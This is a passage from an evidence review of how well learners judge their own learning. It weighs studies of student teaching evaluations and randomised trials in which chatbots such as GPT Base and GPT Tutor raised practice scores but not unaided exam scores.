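Kirk-Johnson and colleagues did not vary effort while holding everything else constant, so a student who found the material hard might have reported more effort and less learning for that reason alone. They partly dealt with this by adjusting for how many blanks each student filled in correctly, and effort still predicted perceived learning. Hoch and Sidi concluded that ratings of effort are also prone to misleading cues, so a student who reports little effort may have thought harder than she realises.

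Two days later, the undergraduates took a test on all three passages. Those who had chosen self-testing for the third passage remembered 7.95 of its 15 facts, compared with 6.40 for those who had chosen to reread. But students who choose the harder method may remember more anyway. On the first two passages, where the researchers assigned the method, students remembered slightly more after rereading (8.31 facts) than after self-testing (7.69), a difference that could be due to chance. These results don't clearly show that the students who thought self-testing taught them less were wrong.

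### Desirable difficulties and their limit

Robert Bjork, one of the researchers in the painting experiments, introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that make learning harder at first but improve later recall or use. They include self-testing, mixing examples, and spreading study over several days. The difficulty is desirable only if it makes the learner do something useful that she is able to do, such as searching her memory or comparing different types of problems.

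A 2014 review by Christopher Rowland, cited by Kirk-Johnson and colleagues, pooled many experiments and found that self-testing without feedback reliably beat rereading when learners got more than half of the practice questions right. Below that, it might not help at all. Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled about 70% of the passage in practice, while the undergraduates who did no better with self-testing had filled in only 54% of the blanks. Among those undergraduates, the ones who did well in practice also gained more from self-testing relative to rereading, with a correlation of 0.49.

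A student who cannot fill in a blank and never sees the answer has practised nothing, whereas one who rereads the full sentence at least sees the right word. Showing a student the answer after a failed attempt gives her something to learn. The same limit should apply to a guided tutor. A hint that lets a pupil take the next step may be worth the effort, but a series of questions she cannot answer would leave her frustrated and no better at percentages.

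Other difficulties help no one. A lecturer who mumbles and loses her place is harder to follow, and students in the delivery experiments disliked that version without learning more from it. So neither a low rating nor a high one proves that the teaching is good. If pupils complain that a tutor is too hard, their teacher cannot tell from the complaint whether they are struggling productively or are stuck. She would need to see whether they get the practice questions right, and then how they do on an unaided test.

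### Who misjudges most, and what helps

Beginners have the least knowledge with which to judge an explanation. A pupil who already understands percentages can check an explanation by predicting the next line, and will probably notice a wrong step. A beginner can tell only whether each line seems to follow from the one before, which is much easier than producing the line herself. The Harvard researchers make a similar argument in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, a summary for general readers in TheScienceBreaker. They cite the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject are poor at assessing their own ability in it.

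That effect is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose every pupil in a class guesses that she will score 60%, whatever she knows. Those who score 30% overestimate themselves by 30 points and those who score 90% underestimate themselves by 30, so the weakest pupils look overconfident even though no pupil had any insight into her own performance. A better reason to expect beginners to misjudge themselves is that they lack the knowledge to check their own work. The Harvard data give this some support. Knowing a subject also doesn't guarantee knowing how learning works. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues cite studies in which even advanced psychology students had mistaken beliefs about how memory works.

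The most direct way for learners to correct a judgement of their own learning is to attempt something without help and then check the answer. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* advises students to use flash cards but not to look at the answer until they have tried to remember all of it, because the attempt makes their self-evaluation accurate. Learners do use their results to judge how much they have learned. In experiments by Kirk-Johnson and colleagues, students who filled in more blanks correctly also thought they had learned more from self-testing.

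The attempt at recall should not come too soon, however. If Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders had tested themselves after five minutes, they would have done very well and felt even surer of their method. Testing themselves a day or two later would have shown them how much they had forgotten. In 1991, Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky found that people predicted their later recall of word pairs much more accurately if they waited a while before judging than if they judged immediately after study. Right after study, the answer is still in mind, so people feel sure they will remember it.

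Trying both methods can help learners judge them, but the evidence is mixed. Right after using each method, the undergraduates in the two-day experiment rated rereading almost a point higher for learning. When they compared the two later in the same session, they no longer judged either significantly better. But the adults who learned bird families still preferred blocks when they compared them with mixed examples. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw that they had done better with mixed examples, yet often still believed blocks were more effective.

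Kornell and Bjork's students tried both study methods and received feedback, but they could not say which artists they had studied with which method. They may therefore have been unable to tell which method had helped them more. A teacher could have pupils study one topic by rereading and another by self-testing, then show them separate scores a week later instead of a single total, so they could see which method had worked.

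### A complete solution from a chatbot

A chatbot that solves a percentage problem on request gives a pupil several of these cues at once. The solution arrives in seconds, each line follows from the last, and she makes none of the false starts she would have made on her own. If she judges her learning by ease, she will probably feel that she has learned a lot. But she has not had to recall the method or choose it from several, so reading the solution is closer to rereading than to self-testing. If she asks for ten solutions to the same kind of problem, she is also studying in a block.

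The pupil's practice score could mislead her too. In the experiments by Kirk-Johnson and colleagues, learners could sensibly take a high practice score as a sign of learning, because they had filled in the blanks themselves. The pupil's ten out of ten includes the chatbot's work, so a usually helpful cue will make her overconfident unless she allows for that.

A complete solution can still be useful. A pupil who would fail most of the problems unaided might learn more from reading a correct solution than from struggling without feedback, as the results near the 50% limit suggest. She could also try the problem first and then ask for the solution, so that it serves as feedback on her attempt. What she does before and after reading the solution probably matters as much as how smoothly it reads.

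The laboratory experiments each support a separate part of this account. Researchers have shown that smooth delivery can raise perceived learning without raising test scores, that people who reread can be overconfident about a test a week away, and that learners tend to take effort as a sign of poor learning. These experiments used lectures, passages or pictures, not chatbots. It is reasonable to infer that their results extend to a chatbot's solution, because the solution has many of the same features.

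In the 2026 experiment on AI feedback, learners found the AI's comments clearer than an educator's but learned about as much from either. This resembles the result for the smooth lecture, although the comments differed in content as well as style. In a trial in Turkish schools, researchers compared pupils' own impressions with their exam scores after practice with a chatbot. This tests whether pupils notice when they have learned less, but it does not isolate fluency as the cause.

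Researchers could isolate the effect of smooth presentation by borrowing the design of the lecture experiments. They would give two groups the same correct solution, one in a smooth version and the other in a halting version, ask learners to predict their score on a test a week later, and then give the test without the chatbot. A third group could attempt each problem before seeing the smooth version, to show how much the attempt adds and whether it makes learners' predictions more accurate.

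## What happened when universities and employers relied on learners' ratings?

American universities began asking students to rate their teachers in the 1920s, and the practice spread in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Students typically score the instructor and the course on a five-point scale in the last weeks of term. Administrators compare each class's average with the department's when they decide on hiring, pay and promotion. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) reports that nearly all colleges in North America do this. Researchers also use these ratings as an outcome measure, as in the AI trial across 19 universities.

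Early research suggested that students learned more from highly rated teachers. Later analyses found a weak link or none. In two studies that followed students into later courses, the teachers who prepared them best tended to get lower ratings.

### Comparing sections of one course

Researchers study large courses that a university splits into sections, each with its own instructor. Comparing these instructors is more informative than comparing a physics lecturer with a poetry lecturer, whose students and exams differ. Ideally, all sections follow the same outline and take the same final exam, students are assigned to sections at random, and they rate the instructor before the exam. The researchers average the ratings and the exam marks within each section, then correlate the averages. This is the between-tutor comparison from the invented example of four pupils, so it suits an administrator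 who has to choose among teachers.

The number of sections matters more than the number of students. A course with 1,000 students in ten sections gives only ten pairs of averages. Centra (1976), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Their Relationship to Student Learning*, compared 72 sections of seven courses, or about ten per course. Students had joined sections at random in only two of the courses.

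Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, pooled data from 68 courses of this kind. The average correlation with achievement was 0.43 for ratings of the instructor and 0.47 for ratings of the course. Cohen concluded that students do "a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers", and later reviews and guides for new lecturers repeated the finding. In a sample charted by Greenwald (1997), the number of publications critical of student ratings fell from 15 in 1976–1980 to three in 1981–1985.

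Uttl and colleagues reanalyzed Cohen's data and found that the strongest correlations came from the smallest studies. Two early studies in their own collection show why small studies mislead. Both compared five sections of an introductory psychology course, but one found a correlation of 0.89 and the other found −0.80. The largest study compared 190 sections of a microeconomics course and found 0.04.

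In a study of only five sections, one unusual class can change the correlation from strongly positive to strongly negative. The correlation also has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, whereas 0.20 is enough with 100 sections. If journals prefer significant results, and researchers are more likely to report those that favour ratings, the small studies that get published will show correlations that are too high. Cohen added to this bias by giving a study of five sections the same weight as one of 75.

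The table gives the correlation between ratings of the instructor and achievement, which Uttl and colleagues estimated in four ways. Results shrink as studies get larger, and for the last column they used that trend to estimate the correlation in a very large study.

| Studies | All studies counted equally | Larger studies count more | Only studies with 30 or more sections | Corrected for small-study effects |
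|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's collection (62 that met his own criteria) | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| All 97 studies found by January 2016 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' earlier ability or knowledge | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

The last row matters because students usually pick their own sections. Suppose the best-prepared students all sign up for a popular lecturer's section. That section will get high ratings and high marks even if she teaches no better than anyone else. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each section's marks with the marks predicted from its students' earlier results.

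Small samples therefore explain only part of the drop. Correcting for them reduced Cohen's figure from 0.43 to 0.27, which would still make ratings somewhat informative. The rest of the drop came from adding newer studies and then keeping only those that adjusted for ability. The paper's title says that ratings and learning "are not related", which slightly overstates the results. The 95% confidence interval for the final estimate runs from −0.17 to 0.07, so a correlation as large as Cohen's is very unlikely but a slight positive one is possible. The correction also treats the strong results of small studies as a distortion, though some of those results may reflect real differences between courses.

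### Why later grades are a harder test

All these studies measured learning at the end of the course, so a teacher who drilled students on likely exam questions would look effective. Results in later courses are harder to inflate this way because other people teach those courses and set the exams. Students must also remember the material months later and use it on different kinds of problems. If the later courses are compulsory, a bad teacher's students stay in the data because they can't drop the subject.

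Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found these conditions at the US Air Force Academy. Their data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of about 20 in compulsory courses. All sections of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and each professor marked the same exam question for every student, so a lenient professor could not give his own students an advantage. Afterwards, even humanities majors had to take a second calculus course and several engineering courses, again in random sections.

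Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse than expected each calculus professor's students did in calculus, and how they did in the later courses. Professors with higher ratings had students who did better in calculus and worse later. This held for all six survey questions they reported, including the one about how much students had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh in calculus results.

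The differences were small. A professor one SD better than average raised students' grades by only about 0.05 SD, both in calculus and in later courses. When students rated the amount they had learned one point higher, their professor's effect on calculus grades was 0.59 SD higher and the effect on later grades was 0.47 SD lower, measured against the spread among professors. For a single student, that is a rise in calculus grades and a fall in later grades of roughly 0.03 SD or less each.

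The negative result is also less certain than the positive one. Only three of the six negative links were significant at the usual 5% level. In an earlier working paper that covered other subjects as well as calculus, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, a milder finding. They focused on calculus in the published paper because chemistry and physics professors could mark their own students' exams.

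Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus, while students of more experienced professors did better in later courses. Every professor saw the exam in advance, so Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced ones may have kept closely to the tested material while the others taught more broadly. They also suggest that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it. In that case, the experienced professors' students did better later because of their disappointing grades, and they were not overlooking good teaching when they rated those professors lower.

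Carrell and West's estimates also help explain why studies of sections find such weak correlations between ratings and exam marks. By a rough calculation from their figures, the professor accounts for only about 4% of the variation in average calculus marks between sections of 20 students, even after adjusting for ability. The rest comes from which students are in the section and from events in that class. Even ratings that ranked the professors perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.2 with a section's exam average. A correlation near zero is still disappointing, but it doesn't prove that students cannot recognise a good teacher. Professors may differ more at universities with less uniform courses.

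Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, found a similar result at Bocconi University in Milan, whose graduates mostly enter the normal job market. They studied the 1998–99 entrants, the only cohort the university had randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. Teachers of the same course used the same syllabus and exam. Teachers whose students scored well on that exam got better ratings, but teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ones.

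In a 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues estimated an average gap of about 0.23 SD in later grades between students of the best and worst teachers. That corresponded to about 1.4% of a graduate's starting wage, or €14 a month. This gap does not conflict with the smaller Air Force figure, because it compares the best and worst teachers, while the Air Force figure describes a typical difference between professors.

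Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own classes' exams, although a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. Generous marking could therefore explain part of the link between high grades and high ratings at Bocconi, though not in Air Force calculus. It cannot easily explain why the more effective teachers got lower ratings.

Braga and colleagues propose that students rate their overall experience of a course, including the effort it took. Demanding teachers prepare students well for later courses, but the work is hardest on the weakest students, who may give these teachers lower ratings. Consistent with this, ratings agreed better with teachers' measured effectiveness in classes with more high-scoring students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, even though the questionnaire asked about the whole course and they filled it in before that day's lecture. The explanation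 resembles the laboratory finding that learners take effort as a sign of poor learning, except that here students who dislike hard work could mark a teacher down while knowing they had learned a lot.

Gilbert and Gilbert (2025) found a similar pattern in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, which compared evaluations of veterinary courses with grades and with scores on a separate exam. Ratings were higher in courses that gave more A grades (correlation 0.38) and slightly lower in courses where students did better on the separate exam (correlation −0.18). The second correlation is small, and the researchers did not assign students or courses at random.

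Sangwa and Nsabiyumva (2025) pooled 89 studies in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning*. They found no correlation between ratings and later performance, and a negative one after adjusting for grades, according to *What Can We Learn from Course Evaluations?*, a page for teaching staff at the University of Maine at Presque Isle. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, so for now it adds little support to the Air Force and Bocconi results.

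### Ratings of workplace training

Employers usually ask trainees to fill in a form at the end of a course. Alliger and colleagues found only weak correlations between trainees' ratings and their learning, which suggests that such a form is a poor substitute for a test, especially if it asks only about enjoyment. An employer that kept the courses its staff enjoyed most would probably teach them little more than if it had chosen courses at random.

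Employers can also ask trainees how much they now know, but the answers are an imperfect measure of learning. In 2010 Sitzmann and colleagues pooled studies from education and workplace training and found that people's estimates of their own knowledge were moderately related to their test results, but more strongly related to how satisfied and motivated they were. When people practised assessing themselves and got feedback on their accuracy, their estimates matched their test results more closely, but even then the estimates were more strongly related to motivation than to test results.

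A trainee who says she learned a lot may therefore mostly mean that she liked the course. Such answers can help an employer predict whether staff will sign up for the next course, but not whether they can operate a new machine safely.

### The case for asking students

Defenders of course evaluations have arguments besides the correlation between ratings and exam marks. The educational psychologist Herbert Marsh treated ratings as a description of what happens in a course as well as a judgement of it. Universities can use them to give teachers feedback and help decide on tenure, and students can use them to choose courses. Students attend every week, while a colleague may observe one class or none, so students are better placed to report whether the lecturer turned up, explained things in a sensible order and returned work on time.

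Ratings could reveal serious neglect even if they correlate weakly with learning. Suppose a department has 50 lecturers, and one cancels half her classes while the other 49 are competent. The head of department would want to know about her low rating, but it would hardly affect the correlation across the department, because most of the variation would come from small differences among the others. The studies of sections were not designed to find such cases, so they don't show whether ratings reveal them.

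The evidence is weaker for the claim that students' views on organisation show how much a class has learned. Kenneth Feldman reported in 1989 that ratings of an instructor's preparation and organisation correlated with achievement at 0.57, the highest of the 31 aspects of teaching he examined. When Uttl and colleagues corrected for small-study effects, the correlation fell to 0.05. A complaint that a course was chaotic is still useful information about the course, and the university can check it.

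Ratings also have to be reliable, meaning that a university would get similar results if it collected them again. Averaging helps, since one student's bad mood matters less among 30 forms than among three. Even so, a 2025 paper by Buchanan, Miranda and Stephens found ratings less stable than universities often assume, according to *When are student evaluations of teaching actually reliable?*, a post by Student Voice, a company that analyses student feedback. A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. If every class gives low ratings to a demanding teacher who prepares students well for later courses, her scores will be stable, but the university will misjudge her teaching.

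The dispute is mainly about what universities should do with the ratings. Even Uttl and colleagues call it uncontroversial for professors to use ratings as feedback for themselves, but they object to administrators using them to decide who gets hired, promoted or fired. Some defenders of ratings argue that students should have a say in how a university judges its teaching. That argument doesn't depend on whether ratings predict exam marks.

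### Do teachers change what they do to earn ratings?

When ratings affect promotion, a teacher can raise them by teaching better, but also by marking generously, cutting difficult material or being more entertaining. Researchers have stronger evidence that these temptations exist than that many teachers give in to them.

Teachers seem to have an incentive to mark generously. Braga and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Anthony Krautmann and William Sander, who found that teachers who gave higher grades got better ratings, even when their students had learned equal amounts. That condition matters because students who learn more should get higher grades and may also be more satisfied, so grades and ratings could be correlated without any leniency. The finding shows that generous marking could raise ratings, but teachers may mark generously for other reasons.

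Teachers respond to ratings when they see them during a course. Cohen's *Effectiveness of Student-Rating Feedback for Improving College Instruction* pooled 22 comparisons between instructors who received their students' ratings in the middle of the semester and instructors who did not. By the end of the semester, the first group's overall ratings were 0.16 of a point higher on average, or more than a third of an SD. Cohen described this as an improvement in instruction, which assumes that ratings measure the quality of instruction. The ratings may have risen because instructors explained things more clearly or because they set less homework, and a common final exam would have helped to show which.

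There is less evidence that instructors change their grading when their jobs depend on ratings. UMPI's summary of the 2025 preprint mentions signs of grade inflation among instructors at institutions that tied contract renewal to ratings. If confirmed, this would be the most direct evidence of the harm that critics fear. But grades can rise for other reasons, such as stronger applicants or a change in university policy, and institutions that tie contracts to ratings may differ from others in ways that also affect grades.

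The Air Force data don't settle the matter either. Calculus was marked jointly, so professors could not have earned high ratings there through lenient marking. They may have earned them by teaching closer to the exam, as Carrell and West suspect. But the researchers did not observe the classes, and their data don't show that anyone taught that way in order to be liked. A professor might focus on the exam because he thinks that is his job, and get good ratings as a side effect.

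A stronger test would follow the same instructors before and after their university began using ratings in promotion decisions, alongside similar instructors at a university that did not. Students would need to take exams that their own instructors neither wrote nor marked, and then go on to compulsory later courses. If ratings and grades rose but results on those exams and in the later courses stayed the same or fell, that would be good evidence that instructors had learned to please students without teaching them more.

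## Did students notice that a chatbot had lowered their exam scores?

At a Turkish high school, pupils who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did worse on the exam that followed than pupils who had only their books. When researchers surveyed the pupils straight after the exam, the chatbot users gave no clear sign of knowing they had done worse. In a later experiment with programmers, the group that learned less seemed to know it.

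Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the school trial in autumn 2023 with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and reported it in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Their 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the chatbots' instructions, the detailed scores and the survey.

### Two chatbots and a textbook

The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic on the board, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem was similar to a practice problem. In one session, pupils practised finding a line parallel to a given line, and an exam problem asked for a perpendicular one. The exam therefore tested whether pupils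 could solve similar problems minutes after practising.

The researchers assigned each class to one set of materials for all four sessions. Control classes practised with their textbooks and notes. The other classes also had laptops with one of two identical-looking chatbots. In five class sessions, problems such as late laptops meant that a chatbot class had to practise without its chatbot, but leaving those sessions out barely changed the results. The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers left the honours classes out of their main analysis, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

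The chatbots differed in their prompts, the hidden instructions that GPT-4 received before a pupil typed anything. The prompt for GPT Base, the answer-giving tutor, told it to help the pupil solve the problem and to "follow the student's instructions carefully." A pupil who asked for the answer usually got one. The prompt for GPT Tutor, the guided tutor, included the instruction "You should in no circumstances provide the student with the full solution." GPT Tutor first asked pupils to show their work and then gave as small a hint as possible.

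GPT Tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. For the parallel line problem, the prompt included the answer, the four steps leading to it, and what to tell a pupil who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3. GPT Base had none of this, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

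### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

The table gives scores out of 100, after adjustment for pupils' previous grades and for differences between teachers, graders, year groups and sessions.

| | Control average | Effect of GPT Base | Effect of GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4 | +13.7 | +36.1 |
| Exam score | 32.1 | −5.4 | −0.4 |

The published abstract reports each effect as a percentage of the control average. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% (13.7 / 28.4), and GPT Tutor raised them by 127% (36.1 / 28.4). GPT Base then lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 / 32.1). The 17% looks large partly because the average mark was low. The loss was about 0.2 standard deviations of exam marks, or about a fifth of one problem on a four-problem exam.

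The size of the loss is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers had planned in advance, showed a gap of 3.5 points, and its interval also excluded zero. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points below the control classes to 2 points above. Pupils who used it learned about as much as pupils with textbooks, although they had more than doubled their practice scores.

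GPT Base raised practice scores by about 18 points among pupils whose grades were in the lower half and by 10 points among those in the upper half. The researchers found no clear difference in how much it lowered the two groups' exam scores. Weaker pupils who judged their learning by their practice scores would therefore have been misled more than stronger pupils who did the same.

### Evidence that pupils copied

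GPT Base might have lowered exam scores by teaching pupils wrong methods, or pupils might have copied its answers without learning any method. To find out, Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Of its replies, 51% were right, 42% used a wrong method, and 8% contained an arithmetic mistake.

Pupils' practice marks followed the chatbot's accuracy. The researchers' estimates imply that GPT Base users scored 36 points above the control classes on a problem the chatbot always got right, and about 9 points below them on a problem where it always used a wrong method. Pupils who read the solutions should have caught arithmetic slips more often than wrong methods, because they already knew arithmetic. But the two kinds of mistake lowered their practice marks by similar amounts.

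If pupils had learned wrong methods from GPT Base, they should have done especially badly on the exam problems that matched its mistakes. The researchers found no clear sign of this where GPT Base had used a wrong method, and only a weak sign where it had made arithmetic errors. They concluded that pupils had mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch".

The chat logs fit that explanation. In every session, the two most common ways to open a conversation with GPT Base were asking for the answer and pasting in the question, which together made up 49% to 68% of first messages. Requests for help made up 8% to 15%. Pupils using GPT Tutor changed their approach over time, and by the fourth session they most often began by offering their own answer. They also spent about two minutes longer per session than pupils using GPT Base. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since asking GPT Tutor for the answer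 did not work.

Copying was also a reasonable way to earn marks, because both the practice problems and the exam counted towards pupils' grades. If the two had counted equally, the average GPT Base user would have finished ahead of the average control pupil, gaining 13.7 points on the practice problems and losing 5.4 on the exam. A pupil who was pleased with the tool was therefore not necessarily wrong about its effect on her grade.

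### What the pupils believed

After each exam, the researchers asked pupils how much they had learned from the session, how well they had done in the exam, and how useful the practice had been for solving the exam problems. They also asked how long the exam had taken and how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have the chatbot's help. Control pupils answered the last question about ChatGPT instead.

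The next table compares each chatbot's users with the control classes. For the first three questions, pupils chose from five answers, such as "Moderately" or "A great deal". The researchers treated these answers as steps on a continuous scale of opinion, so the differences are in SDs of that scale.

| Question | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| How much they had learned | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
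| How well they had done in the exam | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.13 |
| How useful the practice had been | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.27 |
| Exam minutes they would give up | +2.2 | +3.7 |

GPT Base users did worse in the exam but did not report doing worse or learning less. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better than the control pupils, but their marks were no higher. They also rated the practice as more useful for the exam than pupils in the other groups did. These results come from the working paper. According to Dolan's (2026) account for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the published article reports the same pattern of beliefs.

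At Harvard, students rated their learning before they took the test. The Turkish pupils gave their ratings just after trying to solve four problems without help, which should have made their judgements more accurate. But the harm would still have been hard to notice. In most classes, pupils practised either with a chatbot or without one throughout the trial, so those who had used a chatbot could not know what they would have scored after practising from their textbooks. The loss was also only a fifth of a problem, which is smaller than the usual variation between exams.

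The survey could also have missed a small change in opinion. Pupils with better previous grades did better in the exam and also thought they had done better, so their answers partly reflected their performance. If their opinions had followed the chatbot's effect as closely as they followed these differences between pupils, GPT Base would have lowered their opinion of their exam by only roughly 0.1 SD. The confidence interval, from 0.17 SD lower to 0.13 SD higher, includes a drop of that size. The interval for perceived learning includes a drop of more than 0.2 SD. The survey therefore does not prove that GPT Base users noticed nothing, but a teacher who relied on it would have had no warning that scores had fallen.

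The evidence that GPT Tutor users overestimated themselves is more direct, because they rated their exam performance higher than the control group did but did not score higher. The difference in ratings was small, equivalent to moving a pupil from the middle of the control group to about its 55th percentile. It may also be less certain than it looks, because the researchers did not account for similarities between pupils in the same class when they calculated the uncertainty for this question. The increase in pupils' ratings of how useful the practice was is much further from zero and would be harder to explain as chance.

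### Overestimation without a preference for answers

GPT Tutor had a higher estimate than the chatbot that gave pupils answers on all four questions in the table, so the survey does not show that pupils preferred the one that gave answers. A school that used the survey to choose between the two chatbots would have picked GPT Tutor, which was also better for exam scores. But a school using it to choose between GPT Tutor and textbooks would also have picked GPT Tutor, although the exam results were the same. This is only one trial, and the researchers compared each chatbot's ratings with the control group's, whereas others have asked learners to rate both kinds of AI tutor.

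The question about exam minutes measured how much pupils wanted the chatbot's help during an exam. GPT Tutor had raised practice marks by 36 points and GPT Base by 14, so it made sense for GPT Tutor users to offer more minutes even if they did not think it had taught them more.

Practice scores are a more likely cause of the overestimation than the fluency of complete solutions. With hints, GPT Tutor users solved far more practice problems than the control pupils, and they may have expected to do as well alone. Fluency cannot explain all of the overestimation, because GPT Tutor withheld complete solutions and its users were the more overconfident group. The researchers did not test the practice-score explanation.

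Rojas and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a university course, using a different measure of satisfaction, course evaluations. Students with structured access to AI, including guardrails on its use, gave consistently higher evaluations but did not get higher exam scores. In the trial across 19 universities, by contrast, AI designed by instructors improved learning without a detectable change in evaluations.

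### More accurate chatbots

GPT Base gave the wrong answer about half the time, so the trial offers little direct evidence about a chatbot that is always right. Newer models would rarely make mistakes on high-school mathematics. For practice problems where GPT Base made no mistakes, scores on the matching exam problems were an estimated 3.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

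In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. To prevent wrong answers, they gave the chatbot, GPT-5, the problems and their solutions in advance. A participant could type "answer?" and get the correct solution. After a series of problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and participants worked on three more alone. The control group worked without AI throughout. All participants could skip a problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

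| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved alone (AI group / control) | Problems skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass that check by copying from GPT-5, so the researchers dropped 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI. The loss was 0.20 SD, almost the same as for GPT Base in Turkey, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

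In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. The three groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may already have been less interested in the task. Participants also saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. Someone who submitted GPT-5's correct answers would have missed that feedback, which may be one reason the control group did better than those who asked for answers.

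These experiments show that an accurate chatbot can also lower unaided scores. They don't show whether people notice, because the main results do not include participants' ratings of their own learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who always get help never find out what they can do alone, and so become worse judges of their own ability. They propose this as a possible explanation for why participants gave up more often, but leave testing it to later research.

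Scores achieved with AI are a poor basis for judging one's own learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, participants could ask for AI help in the second of three phases. Their scores with help systematically overestimated how well they did without it in the third phase. In that phase, participants who had asked for help correctly solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask, so AI may not have caused the whole gap. The finding also does not show what participants believed about their own ability.

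### Later tests and other learners

In both the Turkish trial and the experiments by Liu and colleagues, students took the unaided test minutes after losing access to the chatbot, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition it measured performance, not learning. The harm could shrink if pupils later catch up in class, or grow if they forget copied solutions faster than ones they worked out themselves. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had lasting losses in performance.

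AI help does not always lower scores. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay, with or without ordinary AI tools, then tested them without AI immediately and again a week later. Students who had used AI did better on both tests, by about the same margin. Learning about a topic for an essay differs from practising a procedure for an exam, and a student can have a chatbot explain an unfamiliar subject and still do the work she will later have to do alone.

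The Turkish results also come from mathematics at one school, when chatbots were new. Pupils with years of experience might judge a chatbot's help more accurately, or might have got into the habit of copying. GPT Tutor was also simple. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A better-designed tutor might raise exam scores, in which case pupils who thought it had helped them would be right.

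### Programmers who seemed to notice

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None had used it before. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete code for the study's two coding tasks. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. According to Anthropic, participants knew that a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

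The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which they took without AI. The difference was 0.74 SD, several times the loss in the Turkish trial. The paper describes it as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

After the quiz, participants rated their learning and their enjoyment on 7-point scales. The group without AI reported learning more, which matched the quiz results, even though they had found the task harder. If these programmers had taken effort as a sign of poor learning, as many students in the laboratory experiments did, they should have rated their learning lower. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and with 26 people in each group it is weaker evidence than the quiz result.

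Some comments from the AI group fit the ratings. Participants wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked, and said they felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Only about a quarter of all participants left comments, and they may have been the ones who struggled with the quiz.

Several differences could explain why the programmers seemed to notice and the Turkish pupils did not. The programmers' loss was much larger, which made it easier to detect. Most of them had programmed for at least four years, so they had more knowledge for judging whether they understood new code. Their 14-question quiz may also have exposed gaps more clearly than the pupils' four-problem exam. AI users trailed the other group most on questions about finding errors in code. They had less practice at this, because the typical AI user ran into only one error during the tasks, while the typical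 participant without AI ran into three.

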